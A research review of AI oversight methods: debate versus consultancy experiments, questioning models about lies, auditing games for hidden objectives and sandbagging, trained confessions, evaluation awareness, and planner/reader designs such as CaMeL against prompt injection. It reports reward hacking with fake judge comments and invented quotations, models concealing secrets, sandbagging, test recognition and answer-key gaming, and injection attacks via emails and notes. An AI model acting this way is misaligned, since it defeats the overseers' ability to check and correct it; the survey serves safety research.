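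### Experts who hide the evidence

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used people as the experts, because skilled human debaters could stand in for more persuasive future AIs. Most were students from New York University's debate team. The judge had to choose between two answers to a question about a science fiction story without reading the story. The experts had read it and could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions in every round and decided when to stop.

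Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The consultant argued for the wrong answer about half the time, and the judge believed it in 40% of those cases. Each consultant could write twice as much per round as each debater, and the debates were about a third shorter, so extra text does not explain the higher accuracy in debates. But the researchers added consultancy four months after they had started collecting debates, and the participants changed over that time, which may have affected the comparison.

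Debate's advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human experts. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, which was not a significant difference. In consultancies, judges did better when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%), probably because it was a poor liar at the time.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) made their AI experts more persuasive by generating 16 versions of each argument and choosing the one a model rated most convincing. Human judges then reached 88% accuracy with debate and 78% with consultancy. AI judges became less accurate when the consultants were made more persuasive, but more accurate when both debaters were.

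Khan and colleagues read every session that a human judge got wrong. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge had been unable to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. Michael and colleagues found the same problem in 52% of their failed consultancies. The consultant quoted passages that seemed to support its answer and avoided the ones that refuted it. When questioning turned up nothing, the judge couldn't tell whether the consultant was hiding a passage or no such passage existed.

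Khan and colleagues' judges mostly got debates wrong because of the honest debater, who had chosen poor quotations in 67% of those debates. A more skilled debater could choose better ones, but a more skilled consultant would hide the evidence even better. Some of the judges' own mistakes would be easy to prevent. In a quarter of the failed debates in the 2023 study, the judge stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other.

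### Judges who already have an opinion

People judging an unfamiliar story start with no opinion, whereas an engineer who has worked with a contributor for years already has one. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants judged factual claims about the disease, such as claims about how well cloth masks work, before and after three rounds with one or two copies of GPT-4o. They could ask questions whether there was one copy or two.

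The accuracy of judges with mainstream views rose from 64.2% to 71.1% with debate and fell from 63.4% to 55.9% with consultancy. Sceptics improved with both, from 62.0% to 69.0% with debate and from 59.3% to 64.3% with consultancy, and the difference between the two arrangements was not significant for them. When a consultant argued against a correct answer, it persuaded mainstream judges to abandon that answer in about 60% of cases and sceptics in about 39%. Distrust may have partly protected the sceptics, though the groups probably differed in other ways too.

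*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and little-known scientific and technical subjects. The study had 507 participants across five conditions, and about half of those in each condition started with a false belief about the general subject. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy did not change significantly with consultancy, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

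These percentages correspond to about 92 people in the debate condition and 80 in the consultancy. The final scores are about nine points apart, which could easily happen by chance with so few people. The difference in improvement is larger, but the debate group started ten points lower and had more room to improve. Carro and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that people can learn from a debate, but weaker evidence that debate beats consultancy.

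The table gives the accuracy of human judges at the end of each experiment.

| Study | Who argued | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 70.1% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 57.6% | 48.8% |

Combining several people's opinions improved accuracy further. When Carro and colleagues grouped people who had read the same debate and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not increase accuracy any more.

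### When the judge is a weaker model

A company whose agents write a patch every few minutes will want an AI to judge the debates. Carro and colleagues got mixed results from AI judges. After reading debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing. The larger models already knew most of the answers, so they had little to gain. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate may work best when the judge is moderately less capable than the debaters.

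In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem and a second model decides whether to agree, so neither model has to defend an answer it judges to be wrong. Debate improved a weaker model's judgement in three of five pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. It made no difference in the other two.

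In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising a wrong solution, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's claims. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a company could test both conditions before relying on a critic. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, which suggests that one independent critique may be enough for the engineer, provided they look up the lines it mentions.

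These experiments used models without further training, whereas the 2018 proposal was about training them. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, reported an early success with training but advised caution because other studies of debate had produced conflicting results. In 2026, two teams trained models on mathematics problems with a weaker AI as the judge.

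*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) studied models trained with an AI judge's approval as the reward. Such a model can learn to exploit the judge's errors, which is called reward hacking. In the basic set-up, a model called Alice solved a problem and a weaker, unchanging judge rated the solution. In the debate version, the same model also played Bob, who criticised the solution before the judge voted eight times. If Alice won six of the eight votes, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25.

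Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy eventually fell. She declared problems flawed, wrote in an authoritative tone and inserted fake comments from the judge. These fake comments appeared in about 90% of her solutions by the time training was 30% complete. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Alice's best score was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when training used the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The more useful result is that her accuracy didn't collapse, because a company that doesn't have the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

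But Bob became unreliable at identifying errors. Even when his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, he learned to attack nearly everything, because he was rewarded only when Alice lost. Some of his criticisms identified steps she had skipped, and others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. When the researchers weakened the judge, he invented quotations from her solution. In early trials without a word limit, he won almost every time by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues now limit him to 150 words, although this also stops him from explaining subtle errors properly. They think debate training will normally teach models to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

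Kenton and colleagues report that in the other team's experiment (Wells and colleagues, 2026), the solver's accuracy rose, but the critic also learned to defeat the judge with spurious criticisms. They attribute the difference partly to that experiment's easier problems, most of which the model could solve before training.

A critic like Bob would probably report the leak in line 412, but it would also report faults in patches that had none. The engineer can tolerate this if each false alarm takes two minutes to check. The problem is worse if the judge is a program that trusts confident criticism, because the critic could then block any patch.

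### What choosing the questions contributes

Debate beat consultancy by about ten points in most of the experiments with people. The two arrangements differ in more than who chooses the questions, so this result alone doesn't show that a rival AI chooses them better than a human judge.

The largest difference is that researchers assign the consultant a side at random. In a debate, one AI always argues for the correct answer, but in half the consultancies the consultant argues for the wrong one. A judge who always believes the consultant is therefore right half the time, however honest the same model would be in normal use. This affects results with AI judges most. Khan and colleagues' AI judge scored only 54% with consultancy, and Arnesen and colleagues point out that it agreed with its strongest consultants over 90% of the time.

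In Rahman and colleagues' combined results, judges were right in about 84% of sessions in which the consultant argued for the truth and 37% of those in which it argued for a falsehood. If judges reacted to each argument in the same way whatever the share p of consultants arguing for the truth, their accuracy would be about 37 + 47p per cent. This gives the observed 60% when p is one half and matches debate's 70% when p is about 0.7. On these questions, judges would therefore do slightly better with an adviser that tells the truth three times in four than with debate, even if their questioning didn't improve. Assigning the consultant's side at random is a deliberately pessimistic test, which suits an engineer who has no idea whether the adviser is honest.

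A fairer comparison lets the adviser choose its own answer. Recchia and colleagues wrote that they knew of no public test with human judges in which any oversight method had beaten a leading model acting as such an adviser. Elasky and colleagues used this comparison with AI judges, and debate still won in three of the five pairings.

The second AI also contributes evidence. Michael et al. and Khan et al. controlled the amount of text, but two opposed parties choose the quotations in a debate, while only one does in a consultancy. The second AI might help by asking about the right passage or simply by quoting it.

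In several experiments, the judge could also question the debaters. Michael et al. and Rahman et al. therefore compared judges who questioned two opposing debaters with judges who questioned a single adviser. This comparison measures the effect of adding an opponent, but not what a judge loses by giving up the choice of questions.

Khan and colleagues came closest to testing whether it matters who chooses the questions. In some consultancies the human judge asked the questions, and in others GPT-4-Turbo asked them and a person read the transcript. They found no significant difference between the two. In debates, judges who could ask questions were exactly as accurate as judges who only read. Elasky and colleagues likewise saw no significant effect in early tests when they let an AI judge ask questions between rounds. Judges who haven't read the story may not know what to ask, as Haiku often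 didn't when it could ask Opus ten questions. But none of these tests let the untrusted model choose its own topics, as the engineer does by saying "take me through this patch".

A direct experiment would vary only the source of the questions. In every group, one AI consultant that has read the story, or the patch, would argue for a randomly assigned answer and reply to six questions, with a fixed limit on the length of each reply. The judge would then give the verdict. The judge would write the questions in one group, and the consultant would choose its own in another. In a third, a rival AI that has also read the material would write them without arguing for any answer. A fourth group could use a fixed list written in advance.

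The rival's questions would need a separate control, because a question like "Doesn't line 412 send the passwords abroad?" gives the judge a hint even if nobody answers it. Another group of judges could see the rival's questions without the replies. If they did nearly as well as the judges who saw the replies, the rival would be helping mainly by giving hints. The experiment should also include rivals that try to lead the judge to the wrong answer, since a company can't assume that its second AI is more honest than its first.

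Such a study would have to be larger than most so far. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between 78% and 88%, it would need about 220 sessions in each group. Detecting a difference between 80% and 85% would take about 900 per group. Michael and colleagues had 96 human consultancies. People could judge a few hundred sessions per group without much trouble, since Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 human judgements over their whole project.

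## Questioning a model to find out what it is hiding

If the engineer doubts what an AI adviser has told them about line 412, they can open the file and read the line. They have no similar way to check its answers to questions about itself, such as whether it lied a minute ago or has its own reason for wanting the patch approved. A model with something to hide can simply answer "no". Researchers have still tried to get useful evidence from a model's answers, at first by asking it unrelated questions.

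### Is Venezuela in Asia?

Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, reported that GPT-3.5 never admitted a lie when they asked "Did you just lie?" So after each suspected lie they asked 48 fixed, unrelated yes-or-no questions. Half concerned lying in general, such as whether it sometimes feels good to lie. Ten were factual, such as whether Venezuela is in Asia, and fourteen had no clear answer, including one in an invented language. The researchers reset the conversation to just after the suspected lie before each question, so no answer could affect the next. A simple classifier then weighted the answers and combined them into a probability that the original statement was a lie.

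To fit the classifier, they instructed GPT-3.5 to lie or to be honest and collected 1,280 examples of each. They counted a wrong answer as a lie only if the model answered the same question correctly under an ordinary prompt. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the classifier scores a random lie above a random honest answer, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was above 0.99 on new topics. It fell to 0.76 when the model played roles in which lying served a purpose, such as selling a phone with a poor battery. When the model had agreed with a user's mistaken suggestion, the AUC was 0.42, worse than guessing. Using the probabilities the model assigned to "yes" and "no", instead of the word it gave, raised the AUC in that case to 0.74.

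The score also closely tracked how likely the model was to lie in its next answers. The classifier could miss a lie if the researchers then instructed the model to be truthful from that point on. It therefore seems to detect a general readiness to lie more than any particular lie. This could be a problem for the engineer if the adviser lies about one line and is honest about everything else. However, the classifier reached 0.98 on models instructed to lie about a single topic.

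Later tests were much less favourable. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, cite Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of tests on which this kind of detector was often close to chance. They then rebuilt the detector for newer models at AISI. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest statements passed, for which chance is again 0.5. The detector's median was 0.85 when a prompt told the models to lie, but 0.50 on 13 models that the researchers had trained to hide something.

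One of these models believed that its user was a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it chose the feminine verb form. When the user asked whether it thought they were male or female, it replied that it had no information, though it had written in its reasoning that it knew and should deny it. The detector also did badly when the researchers only instructed an ordinary model to behave this way, so training can't fully explain the failure. The classifier may have learned how models behave after a blunt instruction to lie, which is a poor guide to how a model behaves when it keeps one secret.

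A second AI that read the hidden models' written reasoning scored 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues had selected training examples in which the reasoning revealed the secret. A model whose reasoning did not reveal its secret would be harder to catch this way.

### Asking directly

Asking a model directly whether it has lied has become more useful as models have improved. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), researchers pressured models to lie in 12 kinds of situation and then asked them whether they had lied. The replies of the largest model, Qwen3-235B, distinguished its lies from its honest answers with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99. Gemma-3-27B's AUC ranged from 0.46 to 0.80, and smaller models were near chance.

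Models did better still when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied. The format may explain part of this, because the simplest version of this question let the model reason before it answered, while the simplest "Did you lie?" required a single-letter answer. But a model that judges a transcript as an outsider doesn't need to know its own motives. A trusted model could judge the same transcript without relying on the untrusted model's cooperation.

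Hopkins and colleagues also trained Gemma models to answer the question correctly. The AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. The labels were also uncertain, since about a quarter changed when GPT-5 reviewed them with full information about each case. The pressure to lie came from prompts in all these cases, so the high scores are little evidence of how well the method would work on a model whose training gave it something to conceal.

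A model's "yes" can also be false. In a forum summary of *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney and colleagues report that an unmodified Llama 3.3 70B, when asked yes-or-no questions, falsely confessed to hidden goals, training in concealment or cheating on tests 17–27% of the time. Suppose one model in a hundred has a hidden goal and always admits it, while the other 99 falsely admit to one 20% of the time. Only about 5% of the confessions would be true.

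### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team builds a model with a secret, and other teams try to uncover the secret without being told what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a well-known one in 2025, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. The model learned about these supposed flaws from invented documents, which claimed, for example, that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. The researchers then trained the model to conceal that it was aiming for high scores.

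Four teams investigated the model. Three had its parameters and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only exchange text with the model, and it failed. This is the most direct comparison between questioning a model and inspecting it, but it includes only one team without access. Because that team lacked both the parameters and the data, the result can't show which mattered more. The data was very revealing, since the documents described the flaws outright. An engineer who rents an adviser from another company would normally have neither its parameters nor its training data.

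Text alone did produce some clues. One technique has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and another has it continue a third-person passage about "the assistant". *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original researchers got information about the secret from 1.2% of samples with the first technique and 11.4% with the second. At 11.4%, twenty independent samples would contain at least one clue about 91% of the time, though the auditor would still have to recognise it among samples that reveal nothing.

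Both techniques depend on the trusted party controlling the form of the exchange as well as the question. A model that has learned to deny something as "the assistant" may not have learned to deny it in another voice. But a developer can remove this weakness through training. In the replication, which trained Llama 3.3 70B harder against confessing, both techniques almost never worked. Automated questioners also failed, even when they were given the secret and only had to get the model to admit it.

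Access to a model's internals and data doesn't guarantee success either. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an AI investigator that could chat with the model, analyse data and use tools that read the model's internal activity. The investigator solved the Marks game 13% of the time under realistic conditions.

A larger set of games suggests that investigators often fail because they ask too few kinds of question. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or a secret loyalty to a country. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, made ten guesses at the end of each session and won if any was right. With chat alone it won 35.5% of the time. It did no better when it could also write the opening words of the model's replies, or use the two techniques from the Marks game.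 But when a helper model produced a varied batch of prompts for one of these methods, the investigator won between 51.6% and 58.0% of the time.

The helper works for the investigator, so the trusted side still chooses the questions. This makes it a safer way to help a weak questioner than letting the stronger, untrusted model write the questions, which helped Haiku most in the ten-bit experiment. The gains depended on how the model had been trained. The best tool found the secret over 80% of the time in models that had learned it from documents describing the behaviour. It helped much less with models that had learned from examples of the behaviour, and hardly at all when those models had also received the stronger training against confessing.

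Tools that read or changed the models' internal activity helped with some of the easier cases, but none matched the best question-writing tools. One of them, meant to push the model towards honesty, lowered the success rate to 22.3%. The investigator also sometimes ignored or misread good evidence that a tool had found, as human auditors presumably do too.

### Innocent models that look guilty

An auditor must also avoid accusing harmless models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models. Two were sandbagging, meaning they deliberately did worse on tests than they could. The team gave the other three odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. The auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, question the models and apply deception probes, which are classifiers that look for signs of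 deception in a model's internal activity.

They classified only one of the five models correctly. They accused all three harmless models of sandbagging, with over 90% confidence in each case according to a forum post about the study, *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*. They gave one of the real sandbaggers only a 25% chance of being guilty and said it was the only model that should be deployed. It had learned to imitate a weaker model's answers, including the mistakes, so its poor results looked natural.

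In a second phase the auditors could also train the models. Training on a single correct worked example from the test restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. But it sometimes improved a harmless model too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging, and the auditors still got only two of the five right. This training is useful for finding out what a model can do, even if it doesn't settle whether the model was holding back. It doesn't help the engineer much, because nobody has a correct worked example of finding a flaw that is still unknown.

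### Paying for a confession

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to give models a reason to answer truthfully. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second text, a confession, when a standard message asks for it after the main answer. The model must list the instructions it should have followed, say whether it followed each one, and note anything it was unsure about. A separate judge model rewards the confession for honesty alone, and this reward never affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheats on a task and admits it therefore keeps any reward it gained by cheating and also gets the reward for honesty.

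In one example, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence so the letter would seem to comply. The third sentence, marked "(12)", has 20 words. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met this requirement.

Across tests that OpenAI designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That figure counts cases where the model did nothing wrong, so the share of violations that went unconfessed must be higher. It would be 8.8% if the model broke its instructions in half the cases, and 44% if it did so in a tenth of them. OpenAI attributes almost all of these failures to genuine confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model hadn't noticed.

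Another experiment used a weak judge that the model could fool. During training, the model increasingly exploited the judge in its main answers, but its confessions became more accurate, even though the same judge scored them. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth with evidence is usually easier than inventing a consistent story. The result is encouraging because critics in debate training learned to exploit a weak judge with spurious criticisms.

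OpenAI calls the work a small-scale proof of concept and says that confessions reveal bad behaviour without preventing it. The incentives also change after training. During training the model isn't penalised for confessing, but if an adviser confesses to the engineer that it skipped line 412, the engineer will reject the patch. This gives a model that aims to get the patch approved a reason to keep quiet, though it makes no difference to one that confesses only out of habit. Builders of auditing games train their models to conceal an aim, but OpenAI had not done so. The standard request does stop the model from steering the engineer towards a harmless question, but the model still draws up the list of instructions and could leave out the one it broke. In training the judge checks that the list is complete, and the engineer would need to do the same.

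### What a question gives away

A model with good evaluation awareness may answer differently because it can tell that the question is a test. This would weaken the assumption, made so far, that its answers are evidence of how it behaves when it isn't being questioned.

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, tracks this during a part of o3's training meant to improve its abilities. At the start, in 2% of samples, the model identified an alignment test as one in its written reasoning. By the end it did so in 20.6%, although this training had included no alignment tests. The rate stayed at zero on tests of ability. The model's reasoning about being tested became much more common in a scenario where it learned that a high score would stop its release, but not when a low score would stop it instead.

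Other models have shown higher rates. *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports evaluation awareness in 54–80% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* (2026) says the testing organisation Apollo Research cited the strength of Claude Opus 4.6's evaluation awareness as a reason it couldn't properly assess the model's alignment. These figures come from different tests, so they don't establish a trend.

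Such reasoning is rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed that a model was reasoning about oversight or scoring in about 0.01% of sampled coding conversations with its own staff, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in sampled ChatGPT traffic. The contrast suggests that something about the tests prompts this reasoning.

A transcript that OpenAI published with this research gives an example. The model received an exam question about a patient on an Australian horse farm, and was then asked whether this text was part of a process developers use to oversee its behaviour. It could answer only "A" for no or "B" for yes. Over nine pages of reasoning, it wrote that real users seldom put markers around a text like this, and that exam questions are typical of tests. It then tried to work out who had written the question and which letter they had marked as correct. "The scoring for evaluation will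 mark whichever letter matches predetermined correct answer", it wrote. It changed its answer several times, appeared to invent memories of files containing the answer key, and finally chose "A".

OpenAI counts this answer as wrong. Anyone who saw only the letter would conclude that the model didn't recognise a test, even though it had written nine pages about almost nothing else. It answered "no" because that was its best guess at the answer key. The engineer's questions could fail in the same way if the adviser answers "Are you hiding anything?" with whatever it thinks a good adviser is supposed to say.

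### How much a good answer is worth

Passing a test is weaker evidence that an adviser has no hidden aim if the adviser can recognise tests. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the engineer's adviser has a hidden aim. An adviser without one always passes, and an adviser with one passes only 5% of the time when it doesn't recognise the test. If the adviser never recognises tests, a pass reduces the chance of a hidden aim from 10% to about 0.6%.

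Now suppose that an adviser with a hidden aim recognises the test 80% of the time and then always behaves well. It passes with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.81, so a pass reduces the chance that an adviser has a hidden aim only to about 8.3%. If the adviser has a separate chance of failing to recognise each test, ten passes reduce that chance to about 1.3%. But if the tests all look alike, an adviser that recognises one will probably recognise them all, and ten passes leave the chance at about 8%. Interactive proofs avoid this problem because the prover can't tell which answer will pass, and in some cases the verifier can hide the question altogether.

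A failed test is still informative, because a model that misbehaves when it suspects it is being tested is unlikely to be safer elsewhere. In the scenario where a high score would stop its release, the finished o3 reasoned about scoring or oversight in 54.5% of samples and still misbehaved in 10.8%. Models can also mistake real computer systems for simulated ones, as they did in the 2026 incidents.

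The measured rates include only awareness that a model puts into words. In a test of whether o3 would falsify records, its rate of misconduct fell from 95.2% at the end of the training described above to 0.7% at release, and its rate of reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons or learned not to write its suspicions down. OpenAI is still working on a way to tell which.

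### Realistic questions and internal evidence

One general remedy is to make tests resemble ordinary work. The company could mix old patches, whose flaws it has since found, with new ones and ask about all of them in the same words. The adviser might know some of the old flaws from public records, so patches that never left the company would be better. The company could also pick some real reviews at random after they are finished and pay a specialist to repeat them. The adviser could not have recognised these reviews as tests, because they were ordinary work when it did them. The specialist would also be checking what the adviser said about the patch, not about itself.

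Another remedy is to look for evidence in the model's internal activity, which doesn't depend on what it chooses to write. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) checked how well eight existing probes do this. They suspected that the probes had learned to detect things that tend to accompany the truth, such as following the user's instructions, rather than truth itself. To test this, they asked for the answers to sums in square brackets, then compared a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets. Two other tests separated truth from what the model was likely to write and from what a character it was playing believed.

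Each of the eight probes failed at least one of the three tests. A new probe, trained partly on correct answers that break instructions, passed all three. But its designers also designed the tests, and they didn't try it on a model trained to conceal something. In Cooney and colleagues' experiment, where the models had secrets, the best probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

OpenAI warns that training a model until the probe no longer reacts, or until the model's reasoning no longer mentions tests, may only teach the model to avoid detection. A company that wants to keep using a probe as evidence therefore has a reason to leave it out of training, and to be somewhat suspicious if it suddenly stops reacting.

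## Software agents split into a planner and a restricted reader

A company may never find out whether a model answers honestly, but it can build its software so that a false answer does limited damage. Security engineers have built agents on this principle to counter prompt injection rather than misalignment. In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in an email, web page or other text that an AI agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The harmful intent comes from this outsider, and the model may have no aims of its own.

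The engineer's forty-file patch could carry such an attack. The stranger who wrote it might have put a comment in one file instructing any AI reviewer to report that the patch opens no network connections. Even a well-meaning adviser could then give the engineer a false answer.

### Two models and a controller

A language model receives its user's request and the text it is working on as one stream of words, and it can't reliably separate the user's instructions from any in the text. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting the work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's requests and can send emails or delete files, but never receives text from outside. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes material between them.

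Suppose the user wants a summary of their latest email. The privileged model sends the controller instructions to fetch the email, store it as $VAR1 and have the quarantined model summarise it. The controller stores the summary as $VAR2 and shows it to the user. The privileged model handles only the variable names. If the email contains an order to delete the inbox, only the quarantined model reads that order, and it can't delete anything.

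Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model has to pick from a fixed list of categories, the controller can check that its choice is on the list, then pass the answer to the privileged model. This relies on the same limit on answer size as a yes-or-no oracle.

Willison also called the solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that leaks outside text to the privileged model undoes the protection. A poisoned summary could also mislead the user into pasting private data into a website.

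### Sending Bob a document

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, describes another weakness in this design. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that Bob's email address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address. An attacker who can edit the notes can make it return a different one, and the privileged model will then follow the right plan but send the document to the wrong person.

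Their own system, CaMeL, has the privileged model write a complete program before any model reads the notes. In simplified form, the program might be:

```
notes    = find_latest_notes()
name     = ask_reader("Which document did Bob want?", notes, type=text)
address  = ask_reader("What is Bob's address?", notes, type=email)
document = fetch_file(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

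The privileged model, or planner, receives only the user's request and descriptions of the tools. An interpreter program then carries out the planner's steps. At each "ask_reader" step, the quarantined model, or reader, must return a value of the type the planner specified, so it can't return a page of argument when the planner specified an email address. The planner doesn't receive the answers. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, an injection that reaches the reader can only alter the value of a variable.

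To catch altered values, the interpreter tags each value with its sources and the people who may read it. If outsiders can edit the notes, the notes are untrusted, and so are the name and address the reader takes from them. Before each action, the interpreter checks the tags against rules written in ordinary code. One rule might allow an email only if the recipient already has access to the attachment. If the attacker substitutes their own address, the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user to approve it. The same rule stops the email if the attacker instead substitutes the name of the salary file, because Bob has no access to that file.

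The planner sets the question and the form of the answer, and the rules limit what the software does with the answer, so the trusted side controls all three. But somebody has to write and maintain the rules, and the rules can't distinguish a genuine new address from a false one. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, worries that users who must approve many actions will start approving everything.

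### Fewer attacks and fewer finished tasks

Researchers usually test such defences on *AgentDojo* (2024), a simulated environment with 629 attack cases and 97 realistic tasks, such as paying bills and booking hotels. Debenedetti and colleagues initially reported that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks. In a revised version of their paper, they reported 77%, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

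Other teams have measured much larger losses. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran CaMeL with five models on 57 of the tasks. The table shows the share of tasks completed without an attack and the share of AgentDojo's standard attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Tasks, undefended | Tasks, CaMeL | Attacks, undefended | Attacks, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 58.6% | 0.0% |
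| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 6.9% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 50.4% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 22.6% | 0.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

CaMeL was just as effective when a model repeatedly rewrote the attacks to get past it. The same rewriting raised the attack success rate against PIGuard, a filter that looks for suspicious text, from zero to 28% on GPT-4o-mini. The few attacks that beat CaMeL were all in the travel tasks, perhaps because a planted hotel review can change a recommendation without changing the plan.

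Agents using CaMeL completed between a third and three fifths fewer tasks than undefended agents. With Claude Haiku 4.5, many tasks were lost even though the attacks almost never worked without the defence. That doesn't show the model is safe undefended, since newer models have probably seen these standard attacks in training. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) recorded no successful attacks on an undefended GPT-5.5, but they caution that stronger attacks have succeeded against every leading model in large tests.

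*SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks in the full benchmark and completed 29 of the 97 tasks. Differences in set-up may explain part of the gap between these results and the original ones. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that switching on CaMeL's rules halved the number of banking tasks it completed. Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that the planner has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any of that output, so it needs an exact description of the format, which AgentDojo doesn't normally provide.

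CaMeL also uses more computing than an undefended agent. With GPT-4o, the median task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). *ToolFence* (2026) attributes CaMeL's slowness to writing programs, rewriting those that fail, and calling the reader separately for outside text.

Task completion falls less when the planner is a better model. On a different benchmark of professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

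### When the next step depends on the text

AgentDojo suits CaMeL because only six of the benchmark's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan along the way. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces 60 tasks that all require it. GPT-4o with no defense completed 53% of them, while CaMeL completed none with any of the four models in the main comparison. CaMeL also let no attacks through, but that means little when it completed no tasks.

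In one of these tasks, the user says that John has emailed instructions for updating a code repository and asks the agent to follow them. The planner can't write the program without knowing what John wrote. But an agent that reads the email and obeys it lets the email's author choose the steps, which CaMeL is designed to prevent. Better software can't remove this conflict, because the user has asked for the email to determine the steps.

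When the planner can foresee the possibilities, it can write a branch for each. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches in AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan never ran. On 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do undefended, the split system succeeded on 28% at the first attempt and on 57% in at least one of five attempts. It used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

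FIDES, a similar system from Microsoft, calls the planner again after each step but still hides the outside text from it. In Foerster and colleagues' tests, it completed about as many tasks as CaMeL when given five attempts, but used 29.6 times as many tokens as an undefended agent because the planner had to process the whole history on every call.

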